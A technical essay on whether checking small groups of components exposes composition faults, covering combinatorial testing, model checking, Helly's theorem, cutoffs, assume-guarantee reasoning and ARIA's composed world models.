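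Fixes followed the structure of the system, a hierarchy with one component at the top, six below it and the rest at the bottom. When a component at the bottom failed, on average 44 percent of the changes were in other components, compared with 10 percent for the middle level and 1 percent for the top. Of the changes outside the failed component, 73 percent were in the same branch. Most of the exceptions involved branches that worked closely together. Anyone choosing small groups of components to check could probably do better by following these connections than by treating all groups as equally likely to fail.

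The measured size of a fix also depends on whether it is counted in functions, files or directories. Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova cite a study by Eldh and colleagues of 362 failures in software at Ericsson, where more than 34 percent of fixes changed at least two files and one changed 25. In the Linux study, the average fix for a concurrency bug changed 3.3 functions in 1.7 files, but only 1.2 directories. Nearly all of those bugs needed two threads or an interrupt to trigger them, so failures that involve several parts at run time can often be fixed within one directory.

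A fix shows where engineers found it convenient to change something, which may not be where the fault was. NASA staff told the researchers that the quickest and easiest way to fix a problem was sometimes through a different component. One mistake in a shared data format could also require changes to a dozen components that were working as intended. But for Ariane 5, the Inquiry Board's first recommendation was to switch off the alignment function after lift-off. This changes only the component that failed, so Ariane 5 would count among the 82 percent of failures with a local fix, even though the inertial unit had worked until engineers put it on a different rocket. The 15 percent is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of failures that are composition faults.

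## Whether covering every small combination exposes the faults

A set of tests can miss faults even though most faults need few settings. A covering array guarantees only that each small combination of the chosen values occurs in some test. For that test to expose a fault, the program also has to reach the faulty code, the mistake has to change something visible, and somebody has to notice that the result is wrong. A 2019 tutorial from SBA Research, a security research centre in Vienna, lists "value propagation" among the remaining difficulties and describes the method as "still no silver bullet".

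### A two-condition fault that pairs can miss

*Masking* occurs when one condition hides the effect of others. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate it with a function that has five on-off inputs. In outline:

```
if a and b:               return 1
otherwise, if c and d:    return 2
otherwise, if e:          return 3
otherwise:                return 4
```

Suppose a programmer types 7 in place of 2 in the line that checks whether c and d are on. The fault seems to have an interaction strength of 2 because that line checks two inputs, but a tester needs three settings to be sure of seeing the mistake: c and d on, and either a or b off. When a and b are both on, the function correctly returns 1 before it reaches the faulty line.

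NIST's set of six pairwise tests for this function happens to expose the fault. If we swap on and off for input a throughout, we get another set that still covers every pair:

| Test | a | b | c | d | e | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | off | off | off | off | 4 |
| 2 | on | on | on | on | on | 1 |
| 3 | off | off | on | off | on | 3 |
| 4 | off | on | off | on | off | 4 |
| 5 | off | on | on | off | off | 4 |
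| 6 | off | off | off | on | on | 3 |

All six tests give correct results because only test 2 has both c and d on, and a and b mask the fault in that test. Tests that cover every 3-way combination will always expose the fault, because at least one of them must have c and d on with a off.

The fault strictly has a strength of 3. But a user who never switches on *a* would report that the function fails when *c* and *d* are on, and a researcher reading that report would count two conditions. Masking can therefore also make failure records understate interaction strength.

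The strength can also make a fault seem harder to find than it is. If five checks like the first one come before the faulty line, each with its own pair of inputs, triggering the fault takes seven settings, with c and d on and one input off in each of the five pairs. A random test would trigger it about once in 17 tries, compared with once in 128 for a fault that needs seven particular on-off settings, because there are 32 ways to get past the five checks.

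Error checks mask faults in the same way. The NIST guide includes a cash machine function that immediately rejects any withdrawal above the account's limit. Kuhn and colleagues suggest four test values for the amount and four for the limit, including zero and a negative number. At least seven of the 16 pairings end in an error straight away, so those tests can't reveal a fault later in the function. All the combinations in those tests still count as covered by the covering array.

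### Recognising a wrong result

A thousand test inputs are of little help if nobody knows what the program should do with them. Kuhn and colleagues call this the "most glaring" problem. The easiest solution is to look only for crashes. NIST also has a research programme on finding faults without knowing the expected output.

Programmers can catch more errors with *assertions*, statements of what must be true at a given point in the code, which the program checks as it runs. In one smart card project, tests that combined covering arrays with assertions could find 80 to 90 percent of errors.

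Assertions catch only faults that violate them. The cash machine function printed in the guide omits two of its own requirements, perhaps because Kuhn and colleagues shortened it. It doesn't enforce an account's minimum balance or check whether the card is stolen. Their sample assertion mentions the minimum balance, so tests could catch that omission. None of the assertions they work through mentions stolen cards, so the function could pay out on a stolen card in many tests and pass them all, even though the fault depends on hardly more than one setting.

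A more thorough approach uses a *model checker*, a program that explores every state of a mathematical model. In NIST's example, a system grants or denies access depending on a user's clearance, a file's secrecy level and whether the user wants to read or write. For each row of the covering array, the tester claims both that the system will not grant access and that it will not deny access. The model checker refutes the false claim, which shows whether the expected result is a grant or a denial. The example's nine rows produce six grants and three denials. Kuhn and colleagues report producing tens of thousands of complete tests this way in a few minutes. However, somebody has to write the model first, and a mistake in it leads to a wrong expected result.

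### Choosing values that matter

Suppose a cash machine should allow withdrawals of up to $300, but the code allows only amounts below $300. The machine correctly refuses $305 and allows $100. Only a withdrawal of exactly $300 exposes the fault, so a tester who didn't choose that value will miss it at any interaction strength.

Testers pick values at each boundary and just to either side of it, because evenly spaced values, though simpler, could miss the boundaries. For a module that restricts access outside office hours, Kuhn and colleagues choose eight times of day, including 8:59, 9:00 and 9:01. Together with the module's other inputs, these times give 448 combinations, and covering every 4-way combination takes 224 tests.

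Some boundaries depend on several factors at once. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes a bug in the planning software for Remote Agent, an artificial intelligence system that controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft during an experiment. The bug depended on particular values of three durations: the engine's start-up time, the time the spacecraft took to turn towards an asteroid, and the time left before the next navigation window. A test engineer had chosen values by intuition or taken a high, a middle and a low one.

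Testing all 27 combinations of three values for each duration may miss a fault like this if it appears only when two durations add up to slightly more than the third duration. Smith and colleagues found their fault by luck while integrating the software. They suggest using the equation that relates the durations to choose test values.

### Detection in practice

Smith and colleagues described the planner's inputs with 20 factors. One set of tests changed a single value at a time from a standard plan, and another covered every pair of values. Some bugs kept the planner from finding a plan in time, and others made it produce incorrect plans. The rest were in the planner's interfaces or its search engine.

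| Kind of bug | Found by changing one value | Added by pairs | Found only in other ways | Found by the first two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 1 | 97 |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 | 82 |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 | 54 |
| Engine | 22 | 5 | 30 | 47 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 | 67 |

Kuhn and Reilly reported that pairwise testing detected 88 percent of the planning bugs and half of the rest, but those rates include bugs found by tests that changed one value at a time. Those tests had already exposed 104 of the 129 bugs, so testing pairs contributed less than the rates suggest.

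The 64 bugs that these tests missed did not necessarily involve three or more factors. People found some of them with 22 cases written to test the interfaces, and others by chance during development. The 20 factors mostly described the spacecraft's goals and starting state, so an interface bug could easily depend on something the array left out.

The 289 test cases took nearly six work-weeks for each new version, most of it manual work. Running them took only a tenth of a week. Testers spent three weeks updating and debugging the cases and tools, and much of the remaining time working out why tests had failed. For software like this, generating more combinations automatically would not reduce that manual work.

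Kuhn and Okun, in *Pseudo-Exhaustive Testing for Software*, ran a more controlled experiment on a module of TCAS, the system that warns pilots of an impending collision. The module has 12 inputs, which gave 230,400 possible combinations with the values they chose. Researchers had planted faults in 41 versions of the program, for example by replacing ">=" with ">" or dropping a condition. Kuhn and Okun removed duplicates and one change that had no effect, which left 38 faults to find. They used a model checker to produce the expected results.

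| Combinations covered | Tests | Faults caught by this set | Faults caught by this set or a smaller one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-way | 156 | 20 | 20 |
| 3-way | 461 | 28 | 28 |
| 4-way | 1,450 | 34 | 34 |
| 5-way | 4,309 | 36 | 38 |
| 6-way | 11,094 | 37 | 38 |

NIST's table of failure data lists TCAS as reaching 100 percent at five conditions. That figure comes from the last column here, which pools the results of several test sets, so it doesn't show that each fault needs five settings or fewer. The 6-way tests missed a fault, which must need at least seven particular settings if those tests really included every 6-way combination. By the same reasoning, the two faults that the 5-way tests missed need at least six.

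Kuhn and Okun explain that covering a set of combinations often leaves some inputs free. The model checker filled these in arbitrarily, so the larger test sets didn't contain the smaller ones. A smaller set could therefore catch a fault by luck that a larger one missed. A lucky catch is most likely when many different combinations trigger the fault, as in the function with five checks.

NIST says that in multiple studies 4-way to 6-way coverage detected all the faults that exhaustive testing found. The TCAS tests came close, missing one fault in 38, but even one miss matters when the purpose is to show that no faults remain. Catching the last few faults also took many more tests, raising the total from about eight tests per fault caught with pairwise coverage to about 300 with 6-way coverage.

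In *Applying Combinatorial Testing to Large-scale Data Processing at Adobe*, Kacker, Kuhn and Smith (2019) applied the method to a working product that collects, compresses and processes data about website users. They judged the method by the new defects it found instead of by known ones, and concluded that it improved Adobe's existing checks. New defects are good evidence that the method is useful, but they can't show how many defects the tests missed.

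### The same number of random tests

Random tests are much easier to generate than covering arrays. Since each one has one chance in *v*^*t* of including a particular *t*-way combination, the chance that *N* random tests all miss it is

(1 − *v*^(−*t*))^*N*

If each test picks its settings uniformly at random, the chance that 300 tests all miss a particular combination of six on-off factors is (63/64)^300, or about 0.9 percent. For four factors with ten values each and 20,000 tests, it is (9,999/10,000)^20,000, or about 13.5 percent.

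The 20,000 tests come from NIST's 2004 estimate for covering all 4-way combinations of 20 such factors. By 2010 NIST had a tool that could build the array, and it needed 48,374 tests. With that many random tests, the chance of missing a given combination falls to 0.8 percent. Kuhn and colleagues compared their arrays with random tests for a range of problems, including these:

| Factors | Values each | Combinations | Tests in the array | Covered by as many random tests (%) | Random tests needed to cover all |
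|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2-way | 10 | 89 | 18 |
| 10 | 10 | 2-way | 172 | 82 | 808 |
| 20 | 2 | 4-way | 66 | 98 | 140 |
| 20 | 10 | 4-way | 48,374 | 99 | 157,390 |

Random tests do fairly well when there are many factors, because a covering array then has to be large too. But to cover the last few combinations, random testing needs on average about three to four times as many tests as a covering array does.

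The last few combinations matter more when a program has many faults. Suppose random tests cover 99 percent of the 4-way combinations and a program has 100 independent faults, each triggered by one of those combinations. On average the tests will miss only one fault, which is excellent if the goal is to find bugs. But the chance of catching all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, which is far too low to support a guarantee that no faults remain.

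A covering array can also include fewer of the larger combinations than the same number of random tests. In one example, NIST's pairwise array included 43 percent of the 4-way combinations and 22 percent of the 5-way ones, while random tests included 50 percent and 31 percent. An efficient array packs the pairs into few tests, which leaves less room for larger combinations to appear by chance. Kuhn and colleagues think this lower coverage may explain why pairwise tests detected slightly fewer failures than random ones in one experiment.

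Kuhn and colleagues write that studies have found an advantage for covering arrays over random tests in most problems and no difference in some. An array is worth building if each test is expensive, for example because somebody has to connect equipment by hand, or if there are few factors with many values each. It is also the better choice when the tester needs to know that every combination up to a certain size is covered. With 100 factors, a tool may take hours or days to build a 4-way array, or fail. In that case, Kuhn and colleagues suggest generating random tests, measuring which combinations they cover and adding tests for the rest.

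### Failures that depend on order and timing

Remote Agent's planner worked without a fault in flight, but its executive, which carried out the plans, failed. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, reports that the executive stopped responding less than 24 hours into the experiment in May 1999. Two threads had each ended up waiting for an event that only the other could provide. More than 300 hours of testing on the ground had not revealed the fault.

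Havelund and colleagues had found a fault of the same form in another part of the code two years earlier. A monitoring thread there checks whether anything has changed and, if nothing has, sleeps until a signal wakes it. If something changes after the check but before the thread falls asleep, the thread misses the signal and goes to sleep anyway. The harmful order has only three steps: check, signal, sleep. But none of the program's ordinary inputs controls whether the signal arrives in that gap, so covering every combination of inputs would not ensure that a test triggered the fault.

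Havelund and colleagues found this earlier fault with a model checker, which tried every order in which the threads could run. Writing the model took about 12 person-weeks, and the checker explored it in at most 20 seconds. The model had 500 lines and the original program about 3,000, and they acknowledge that their simplifications may have left out some errors. *Mars Code*, an article about the software for NASA's later Mars Science Laboratory mission, describes using model checkers to look for the same kind of fault in critical code.

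The Mars Pathfinder deadlock had a different cause, which Kuhn and colleagues identified as a *priority inversion*. Typically, a low-priority task holds a lock that a high-priority task needs. With only those two tasks, the high-priority one waits briefly until the lock is released. But a medium-priority task can keep interrupting the low-priority one, so the high-priority task may wait indefinitely. Testing the tasks in pairs would not reveal this, and even a test with all three would miss it unless the medium-priority task started while the lock was held.

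NIST's sequence covering arrays, which vary the order of events, deal with part of the problem. Two tests cover both orders of every pair of events if one runs all the events in sequence and the other runs them in reverse. NIST started from an array covering every order of any three events to test a system in which operators start a laptop, open an application, run a scan and connect five devices. About 7,000 orders of those eight steps were valid and worth distinguishing, and the testers ran 19.

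If testers treated check, signal and sleep as events, an array of this kind would include them in that order. Making them happen in that order is difficult because the operating system normally decides when each thread runs. An operator can choose which device to plug in first, but can't time a signal to arrive between two steps of a program.

### Security software and AI components

Security testers have a particular reason to want complete coverage, since an attacker may look for the combinations that random tests miss. *Bluetooth Low Energy Security Testing with Combinatorial Methods* makes a similar case for testing wireless devices. Fuzzing, which feeds a program many random or unusual inputs, depends on chance and so may miss faults.

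Simos, Garn and colleagues (2024), in *On Combinatorial Security Testing for the Tor Anonymity Network Client*, used covering arrays to test the Tor client, which people use to browse anonymously. They call the results promising and argue that such tests could supplement Tor's existing ones. Testers would still need expected results to compare against, because a program that reveals a user's identity, unlike one that crashes, may appear to be working normally. Simos, Leithner and colleagues (2026), in *Combinatorial Security Testing*, reviewed ten years of this research and discussed where the methods "may be effective" for current security problems.

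For machine learning and autonomous systems, NIST recommends measuring which combinations a test set or data set already contains. In one example from the guide, four tests of four on-off factors contain 19 of the 24 possible pairs of settings, or 79 percent. For a self-driving car, the factors might be weather, time of day and type of road user. The measurement could show, before the car is on the road, that the training data has no cyclists at night in the rain.

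Adding one picture of a cyclist on a rainy night would be enough to count the missing combination as covered. In a conventional program with well-chosen value ranges, one test of a combination can be enough, because the program should treat other inputs in the same ranges alike. But a learned model might recognise one cyclist in the rain and miss the next, even though both scenes have the same settings.

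## When checking small groups can be proved sufficient

Failure records and test results can show that checking small groups of components is probably enough, but they can't prove it. Mathematicians have proved it for some kinds of system, but only under restrictive conditions, because no single group size is enough for every system.

### Faults that need almost every part

Suppose each of *n* services must start before the next one, and the last must start before the first. If x1 is the start time of service 1, and so on, the requirements are x1 < x2, x2 < x3, up to x*n* < x1. If we drop any one requirement, the others form a chain, and starting the services in that order satisfies them all. But with all *n* requirements, service 1 would have to start before itself.

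An engineer who checks every group of six requirements will miss the fault in a ring of seven. Checking every group of seven would expose that fault but miss the one in a ring of eight. In general, checking groups of any fixed size misses the fault in a ring with one more requirement.

Shared resources cause the same problem. Suppose ten parts each draw 12 watts from a 100-watt supply. Any eight of them draw 96 watts, so all 45 groups of eight pass, but any nine draw 108 watts, so all ten groups of nine fail. A bigger supply makes the fault harder to find with small groups. If the supply is 1,000 watts, it takes 84 of these parts to overload it.

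Neither fault is hard to find by looking at the whole system, since someone could add up the watts or follow the ring around. But they would have to know that power or starting order matters, and an engineer who checks small groups may be hoping to find faults that nobody thought of.

### Requirements on a few shared settings

Checking small groups is enough if all the components' requirements concern the same few numbers and the values that meet each requirement form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. This follows from Helly's theorem. *Helly's Theorem* (Amenta, De Loera and Soberón, 2015) states that if every *d* + 1 or fewer sets in a finite family of convex sets in *d* dimensions have a point in common, then all the sets do. *Bounding Helly numbers via Betti numbers* (2013) gives the contrapositive, that if the whole family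 has no common point, then some group of at most *d* + 1 sets has none.

In engineering, each dimension could be a shared setting, and each set could be the combinations of settings that one component accepts. With a single setting, such as temperature, *d* is 1, so by the theorem checking pairs is enough. Suppose three components accept 10–30, 20–40 and 25–50 degrees. The highest lower limit is 25 and the lowest upper limit is 30, so anything from 25 to 30 suits them all. If no temperature suited them all, the highest lower limit would be above the lowest upper limit, and the two components with those limits would clash, whether there were three components or 3,000.

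With two settings, checking pairs is no longer enough. Suppose a heater needs at least 60 watts, a pump needs at least 50, and their supply provides at most 100 in total. We can satisfy any two of these requirements but not all three. Helly's theorem guarantees that checking groups of three is enough for two settings, however many convex requirements we add.

The ring is consistent with the theorem. Each of its requirements is convex, but there are *n* starting times, so the theorem guarantees only that checking groups of up to *n* + 1 requirements is enough, and the ring has fewer than that. The ten parts have ten separate power draws, so their limit is 11 requirements, and the fault involves ten (nine parts and the supply). The theorem saves work only when the number of shared settings stays small as the number of components grows.

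The group size of *d* + 1 also depends on convexity. Suppose a system has seven operating modes and seven components, each of which fails in a different mode. Any six components can work together in the mode where the seventh fails, but all seven can't work together in any mode, even though they share only one setting. Most of the components' sets of working modes have a gap in the middle, so they aren't convex. Even for otherwise convex requirements, restricting the settings to whole numbers raises the group size from *d* + 1 to 2^*d*, which for ten settings means groups of 1,024 instead of 11.

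The engineer also has to check every group of the required size. Suppose 90 of 100 components work at any temperature, and the other ten each need a different one. Only 45 of the 4,950 pairs clash, so an engineer who tried 100 pairs at random would have about a 40 percent chance of finding no clash. But at most 91 of the components can work at the same temperature. *Helly-type Problems* (2021) describes a fractional version of the theorem for cases like this, but it guarantees only that some point lies in a certain fraction of the sets.

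### Cutoffs for systems of any size

Helly's theorem concerns whether requirements can all hold at once. To prove properties of how components behave over time, researchers look for a *cutoff*. *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues, 2013) defines this as a number *c* such that a property holds for systems of every size exactly when it holds for all systems with up to *c* processes. No algorithm can settle such questions for all systems, so cutoffs exist only for restricted kinds of system.

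Emerson and Namjoshi found cutoffs in 1995 for identical processes arranged in a ring. The processes communicate only by passing a token in one direction, and the token carries no message. *Parameterized Synthesis* (Jacobs and Bloem, 2014) applies the result to a system whose clients share a resource. Every client that asks for the resource must eventually get it, and no two clients may have it at once.

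The second requirement concerns pairs of processes. For any pair in a ring of 1,000, the other 998 processes lie in the two gaps between them. The processes in a gap can affect the pair only by taking the token from one and eventually passing it to the other. Since the token carries no message, a gap with one process has the same effect as a gap with 500, except that the token arrives sooner. The logic that Emerson and Namjoshi used can't refer to the next step, so the property can't depend on that difference. We can therefore replace each non-empty gap with a single process. If two clients could ever have the resource at once in the ring of 1,000, two clients could also do so in a ring of at most four.

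The same reasoning explains the other cutoffs that Jacobs and Bloem list:

| What the property is about | Processes named | Gaps that may contain others | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one process | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A process and the next one | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Any two processes | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A process, the next one and any other | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Aminof and colleagues extended this to other networks. If every process can pass the token to every other, a property that refers to *k* processes has a cutoff of *k* + 1, because one extra process can represent all the rest.

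Small changes to the rules remove the cutoff. If the token can carry a single bit, the problem becomes undecidable even for a one-way ring. No cutoff can exist in that case, because an algorithm could otherwise decide the problem by checking every size up to the cutoff. Roughly, the bit lets the processes in a gap act as a shared memory, and a longer gap can store more. Emerson and Kahlon later found cutoffs for rings in which the token's value can change only a limited number of times.

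The property also has to be simple. A limit on the total power draw involves every process, so these theorems don't cover it. Even a property that names only two processes can lack a cutoff. Aminof and colleagues cite a construction by Clarke and colleagues that gives, for every *c*, a two-process property that holds in a certain family of networks up to size *c* and fails in all larger ones. As *c* grows, these properties nest more statements about which futures remain possible. If we limit the nesting, there is a cutoff.

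With a cutoff of four, an engineer still has to check complete small rings, not four processes taken out of a large one. The check covers large rings only because every process runs the same program. *Symmetric Proofs of Parameterized Programs* (2026) shows how to use the symmetry of a network to prove programs correct for any number of processes. One of its examples is a ring that Emerson and Namjoshi's model doesn't cover.

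### How many telephones a model needs

Telephone users subscribe to different features, so they don't all behave identically. In an example from Zave's *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, Bob forwards his calls to Carol, who has switched on Do Not Disturb. When Alice calls Bob, Carol's phone rings anyway, because the system doesn't apply Do Not Disturb to forwarded calls. The failure involves only two features but requires three people, so a model with two telephones would miss it.

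Calder and Miller worked out how many telephones it is enough to check in *Detecting Feature Interactions*, and gave a fuller account in *An automatic abstraction technique for verifying featured, parameterised systems* (2008). They model in full only the users named in the features or in the property being proved. One example names three users. User 0 blocks calls from User 1 and forwards all calls to User 2, and the property is that User 1 never gets connected to User 0. When the two features belong to different users, the examples name four.

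A single *abstract component* replaces all the other users. It can send a message to any named user at any time. If a named user is waiting for its reply, the model checker explores both the case where the reply has arrived and the case where it hasn't. If a named user calls it, the checker also explores forwarding the call to each named user. The abstract model therefore includes everything that the other users in a network of any size could do to the named ones, along with some things that no real network would do. If the property holds in every run of this model, it holds in every larger network too.

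For one pair of features belonging to different users, checking the models took:

| Model | States explored | Memory (MB) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 users | 162,900 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 users | 15,185,600 | 689 | 1,298 |
| 4 users and the abstract component | 720,000 | 33 | 33 |

Adding a fifth user multiplied the number of states by 93. For the other three pairs of this kind, checking the five-user model ran out of memory. Checking the abstract model, which covers any number of users, took about a minute.

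The proof applies only to properties that must hold in every run and that mention only the named users. A failure in the abstract model does not prove that a real network would fail, because the cause may be behaviour that no real network has. Calder and Miller expect this mainly with *liveness* properties, which require something to happen eventually. In their email model, for example, the abstract component can block a channel for ever, so the checker might report that a message never arrives when in practice it would.

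Calder and Miller's method doesn't work for one of their nine telephone features, "return when free", which lets one user set a flag for another to call back. An unnamed user might clear such a flag at any moment, which their abstract component could not represent. They can exclude such features by inspecting how the program uses its variables, so an engineer can know whether the theorem applies before running the checker.

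### The small scope hypothesis

Most programs have no such theorem. Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, proposed relying instead on the *small scope hypothesis*, which holds that most faults show up in some small example. If so, a tool that tries every input up to a modest size should find most of them. The hypothesis is an observation about the mistakes people make, not a theorem, because a ring of requirements can always be long enough to exceed the size limit.

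Andoni and colleagues tested the hypothesis in 2002. Marinov, Andoni and colleagues tested it more thoroughly in *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*, which covered ten data structures, such as search trees and linked lists. They made between 200 and 300 small changes to the code for each structure, such as replacing "<" with "<=", and then ran every valid input up to a certain size. For the search tree, 41,300 inputs with up to seven nodes exposed 99 percent of the changes. The rate was above 90 percent for eight of the ten structures and about 89 percent for the other two.

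The true detection rates are probably higher, because some of the changes had no effect on what the program did. For one of the two lowest-scoring structures, this was true of every undetected change the researchers inspected. Marinov and colleagues also compared the full set of small inputs with the same number chosen at random from a larger range. The random inputs did worse for five structures, equally well for three and better for two.

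It is hard to know which sizes are too small. One faulty version changed a loop in the code that removes an item from a search tree. Trees with up to four nodes are enough to run every line of that code, but the loop runs at most once, and the faulty version then behaves correctly. A tester who stopped once every line had run would therefore have missed the fault. With five nodes, the correct program runs the loop twice and the faulty one never stops.

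This is good evidence about textbook data structures with one small mistake each, but weaker evidence about composition faults, because the nodes of a tree are pieces of data, not separately built components. It also leaves out faults that appear only above a large threshold, like the one that made a distributed system hang only with more than 1,024 machines.

For some systems, researchers have proved that checking small cases is enough, which the hypothesis only suggests. Pnueli, Zuck and colleagues use a *small model property*, which implies that certain properties need to be proved only on small versions of a system. It usually doesn't cover liveness properties, so they had to develop extra proof rules to apply it to those too.

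### Checking each part against its assumptions

In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, an engineer writes down what each component assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return, then checks the components one at a time, with no need to check groups. According to *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026), the computer scientist Amir Pnueli formulated the method, and it has become a central tool in model checking.

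The simplest rule, for two components, has two steps:

1. Show that component 1 has the desired property whenever its surroundings satisfy an assumption *A*.
2. Show that component 2 satisfies *A*.

It follows that the two components together have the property. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves this for communicating programs. Suppose the combined system violated the property. By step 2, *A* allows everything component 2 did in that run. Component 1 could then violate the property in surroundings that satisfy *A*, which contradicts step 1.

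The same paper proves that a suitable assumption exists whenever the combined system is safe, because a complete description of component 2 can serve as the assumption. Using that description would save no work, so the method is useful only when a much simpler assumption is enough.

The method works very well for the power supply. If the supply assumes a total draw of at most 100 watts, an engineer can give each of the ten parts a budget of 10 watts. A part that draws 12 watts then fails its own check, so checking one part reveals a fault that no group of eight would reveal. However, fixed budgets can reject a system that works. Five parts at 12 watts and five at 5 watts draw only 85 watts, but the first five would fail. The engineer would have to divide the 100 watts differently.

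Circular assumptions can make the reasoning invalid. Suppose service A will eventually send its data if service B does, and B will eventually send its data if A does. Each passes its own check, but together they may wait for each other forever, much as two threads did on Deep Space 1. The simplest rule avoids this because component 2 has to satisfy *A* without any help from component 1. The rule therefore doesn't support circular reasoning, as *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) points out.

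Some circular arguments are sound. Suppose each of two services sends a valid message as long as every earlier message from the other was valid. If the first messages are valid, so are the second, the third, and so on. The argument works because each message depends only on earlier ones. It doesn't work for a promise to send something "eventually", because there is no first step to start from.

Somebody also has to supply the assumptions. *Modular Verification of Open Features Through Three-Valued Model Checking* says that programmers "cannot or will not" write the necessary information by hand, so it presents a tool that generates this information. The tool automatically detected the feature interactions that Robert Hall had found manually in an email system.

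But a tool like this can use only what the model includes. If the ten parts also heat a shared cabinet and the model leaves out heat, the system could overheat even if each part stays within its 10 watts. Ariane 5 failed in a similar way, because the specification of its inertial unit left out the new trajectory.

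## Whether the counts carry over to composed world models

No published study seems to have counted how many components a fault in a composed world model involves. Any estimate has to come from data on software faults, and whether that is reasonable depends on how engineers would join the models and what they would use them for.

### How ARIA plans to join models

ARIA's 2024 call for proposals listed three ways to combine models. A composite can switch between models as conditions change, such as when a power grid goes from normal running to an emergency. Two models can run side by side and agree on whatever they share at a boundary. One model's output can also set another's parameters. The models could be of quite different kinds, such as differential equations and networks of random events. The most ambitious aim was a single coherent composite of every process critical to protecting humanity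 from catastrophe. In *Programme Discussion Report*, Dalrymple (2024) judged that existing languages such as Modelica, which engineers use to simulate physical systems, could not adequately express probabilistic models of this sort or track changes to them.

In the founding thesis, Dalrymple looked for early applications where the science is settled and the main difficulty is that "there's just a lot of moving parts". Composition faults should matter a great deal in such problems.

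The programme has since changed direction. In April 2025 ARIA (2025) still planned to develop machine learning specially for this work, but by November it had dropped that strand because Dalrymple expected general AI models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. According to Ammann, the programme put the strand's £18 million into tools instead. The 2026 plan still includes a common modelling language and "a library of composability results", but its applications begin with cybersecurity, with climate and epidemic models later. On its programme page, ARIA lists eight cybersecurity projects worth £22 million and says that a planned second round of funding for applications such as power grids will not go ahead. One team from the first round interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of supply chain processes and their mathematical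 models. Nobody has yet built the large cross-domain library, so the evidence has to come from smaller or older composites.

### A world model made of small programs

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, built a compositional world model for each of two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. From less than a minute of recorded play, a language model wrote hundreds of short Python programs. Each describes one regularity, for example that a player standing still on a conveyor belt drifts left. To predict the next moment of the game, the system multiplies the programs' predictions together:

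p(next) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × p₃^θ₃ × …

Each θ is a weight fitted to the recorded play, and the system discards programs whose weight falls below 0.01. When the player isn't on a conveyor belt, the program about conveyor belts gives every outcome equal probability, so in that case it has no effect on the product. The model of Montezuma's Revenge is more than 4,000 lines long. An agent that planned with it was the only one in the comparison to score any points there. A standard learning method had scored none after 20 million steps.

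To keep the calculation manageable, the model treats an object's attributes as independent of one another, given what has happened so far. This can create composition faults. Suppose a player near the edge of a platform is equally likely to stop or to walk off and fall. The model correctly forecasts a half chance of horizontal movement and a half chance of vertical movement. But multiplying these forecasts gives a quarter chance to each of four outcomes, including a player who walks off the edge without falling and one who drops straight through the platform.

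Piriyakulkij and colleagues therefore added *hard constraints*, which rule out physically impossible scenes. One requires the player's feet to line up with the top of a conveyor belt. They then compared the model with and without the constraints, on the original game and on a version with the same kinds of objects rearranged:

| | Successful plans, original | Successful plans, rearranged | Next scene exactly right, original (%) | Next scene exactly right, rearranged (%) |
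|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without constraints | 2 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 30 | 43 |
| With constraints | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 31 | 43 |

The difference between nine successes out of 18 and four out of 18 is weak evidence, since a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six. If the effect is real, a tester who measured only how well the model predicts random moments of play would have missed a fault that made plans fail.

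PoE-World doesn't supply the missing count of components per composition fault. Its programs all came from one language model and share the same helper code, and nobody certified each one before combining them.

### Checking a library of forty components

A library of 40 components contains 780 pairs, 9,880 groups of three and 3,838,380 groups of six. A single test of a program with 40 options covers one combination of settings for each group of these sizes, because it sets all 40 options at once.

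If an engineer checks each group of components alone, one check doesn't cover any other group, because each group is a different model. A proof about the grid and epidemic models doesn't apply to the grid and water models. For every group, the engineer has to connect the components, state what should be true of them, decide what will stand in for the rest of the library, and run a new verification. At one hour per group, checking all the pairs would take about a month, all the groups of three more than a year, and all the groups of six 438 years. A thousand computers would reduce the 438 years to about five months.

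The work also has to be redone as the library changes. Each component belongs to 39 pairs, 741 groups of three and 575,757 groups of six, so a new version of one component means rechecking 15 percent of the groups of six. ARIA's call for proposals asked for a language in which a small change to a component requires only small changes to the proofs, and checking every group of six falls far short of that.

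A group check can establish much more than a software test, because a test covers one setting of the inputs, while a proof about six components can cover every state they could reach.

The alternative is to check larger assemblies, chosen so that every small group appears in at least one of them. An assembly of 20 components contains 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 38,760 groups of six. Dividing the totals by these figures gives the fewest assemblies that could possibly be enough. Choosing assemblies at random takes more, but is still fairly cheap:

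| Group size | Groups to check separately | Assemblies of 20, theoretical minimum | Random assemblies of 20 that leave less than one group uncovered on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 780 | 5 | 24 |
| 3 | 9,880 | 9 | 76 |
| 6 | 3,838,380 | 100 | 1,494 |

So about 1,500 assemblies give the same coverage as testing 3.8 million groups separately. A single assembly of all 40 components would contain every group, and a team that wanted only that assembly could check it directly without the counts. The counts matter for a library because its users will combine the parts in ways its builders can't foresee. Some components will also be alternatives, such as two rival models of the same grid, so they can never appear together.

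In an assembly of 20 components, the other 14 can mask a clash among six, just as an early branch can keep a program from reaching a faulty line of code. Large assemblies are also much harder to verify. If each component has ten possible states, six components have a million joint states, which a computer can check one by one. Twenty components have 10^20, which a computer can only sample unless someone finds a proof that avoids checking every state. An engineer may therefore have to choose between proofs about small groups and tests of large assemblies.

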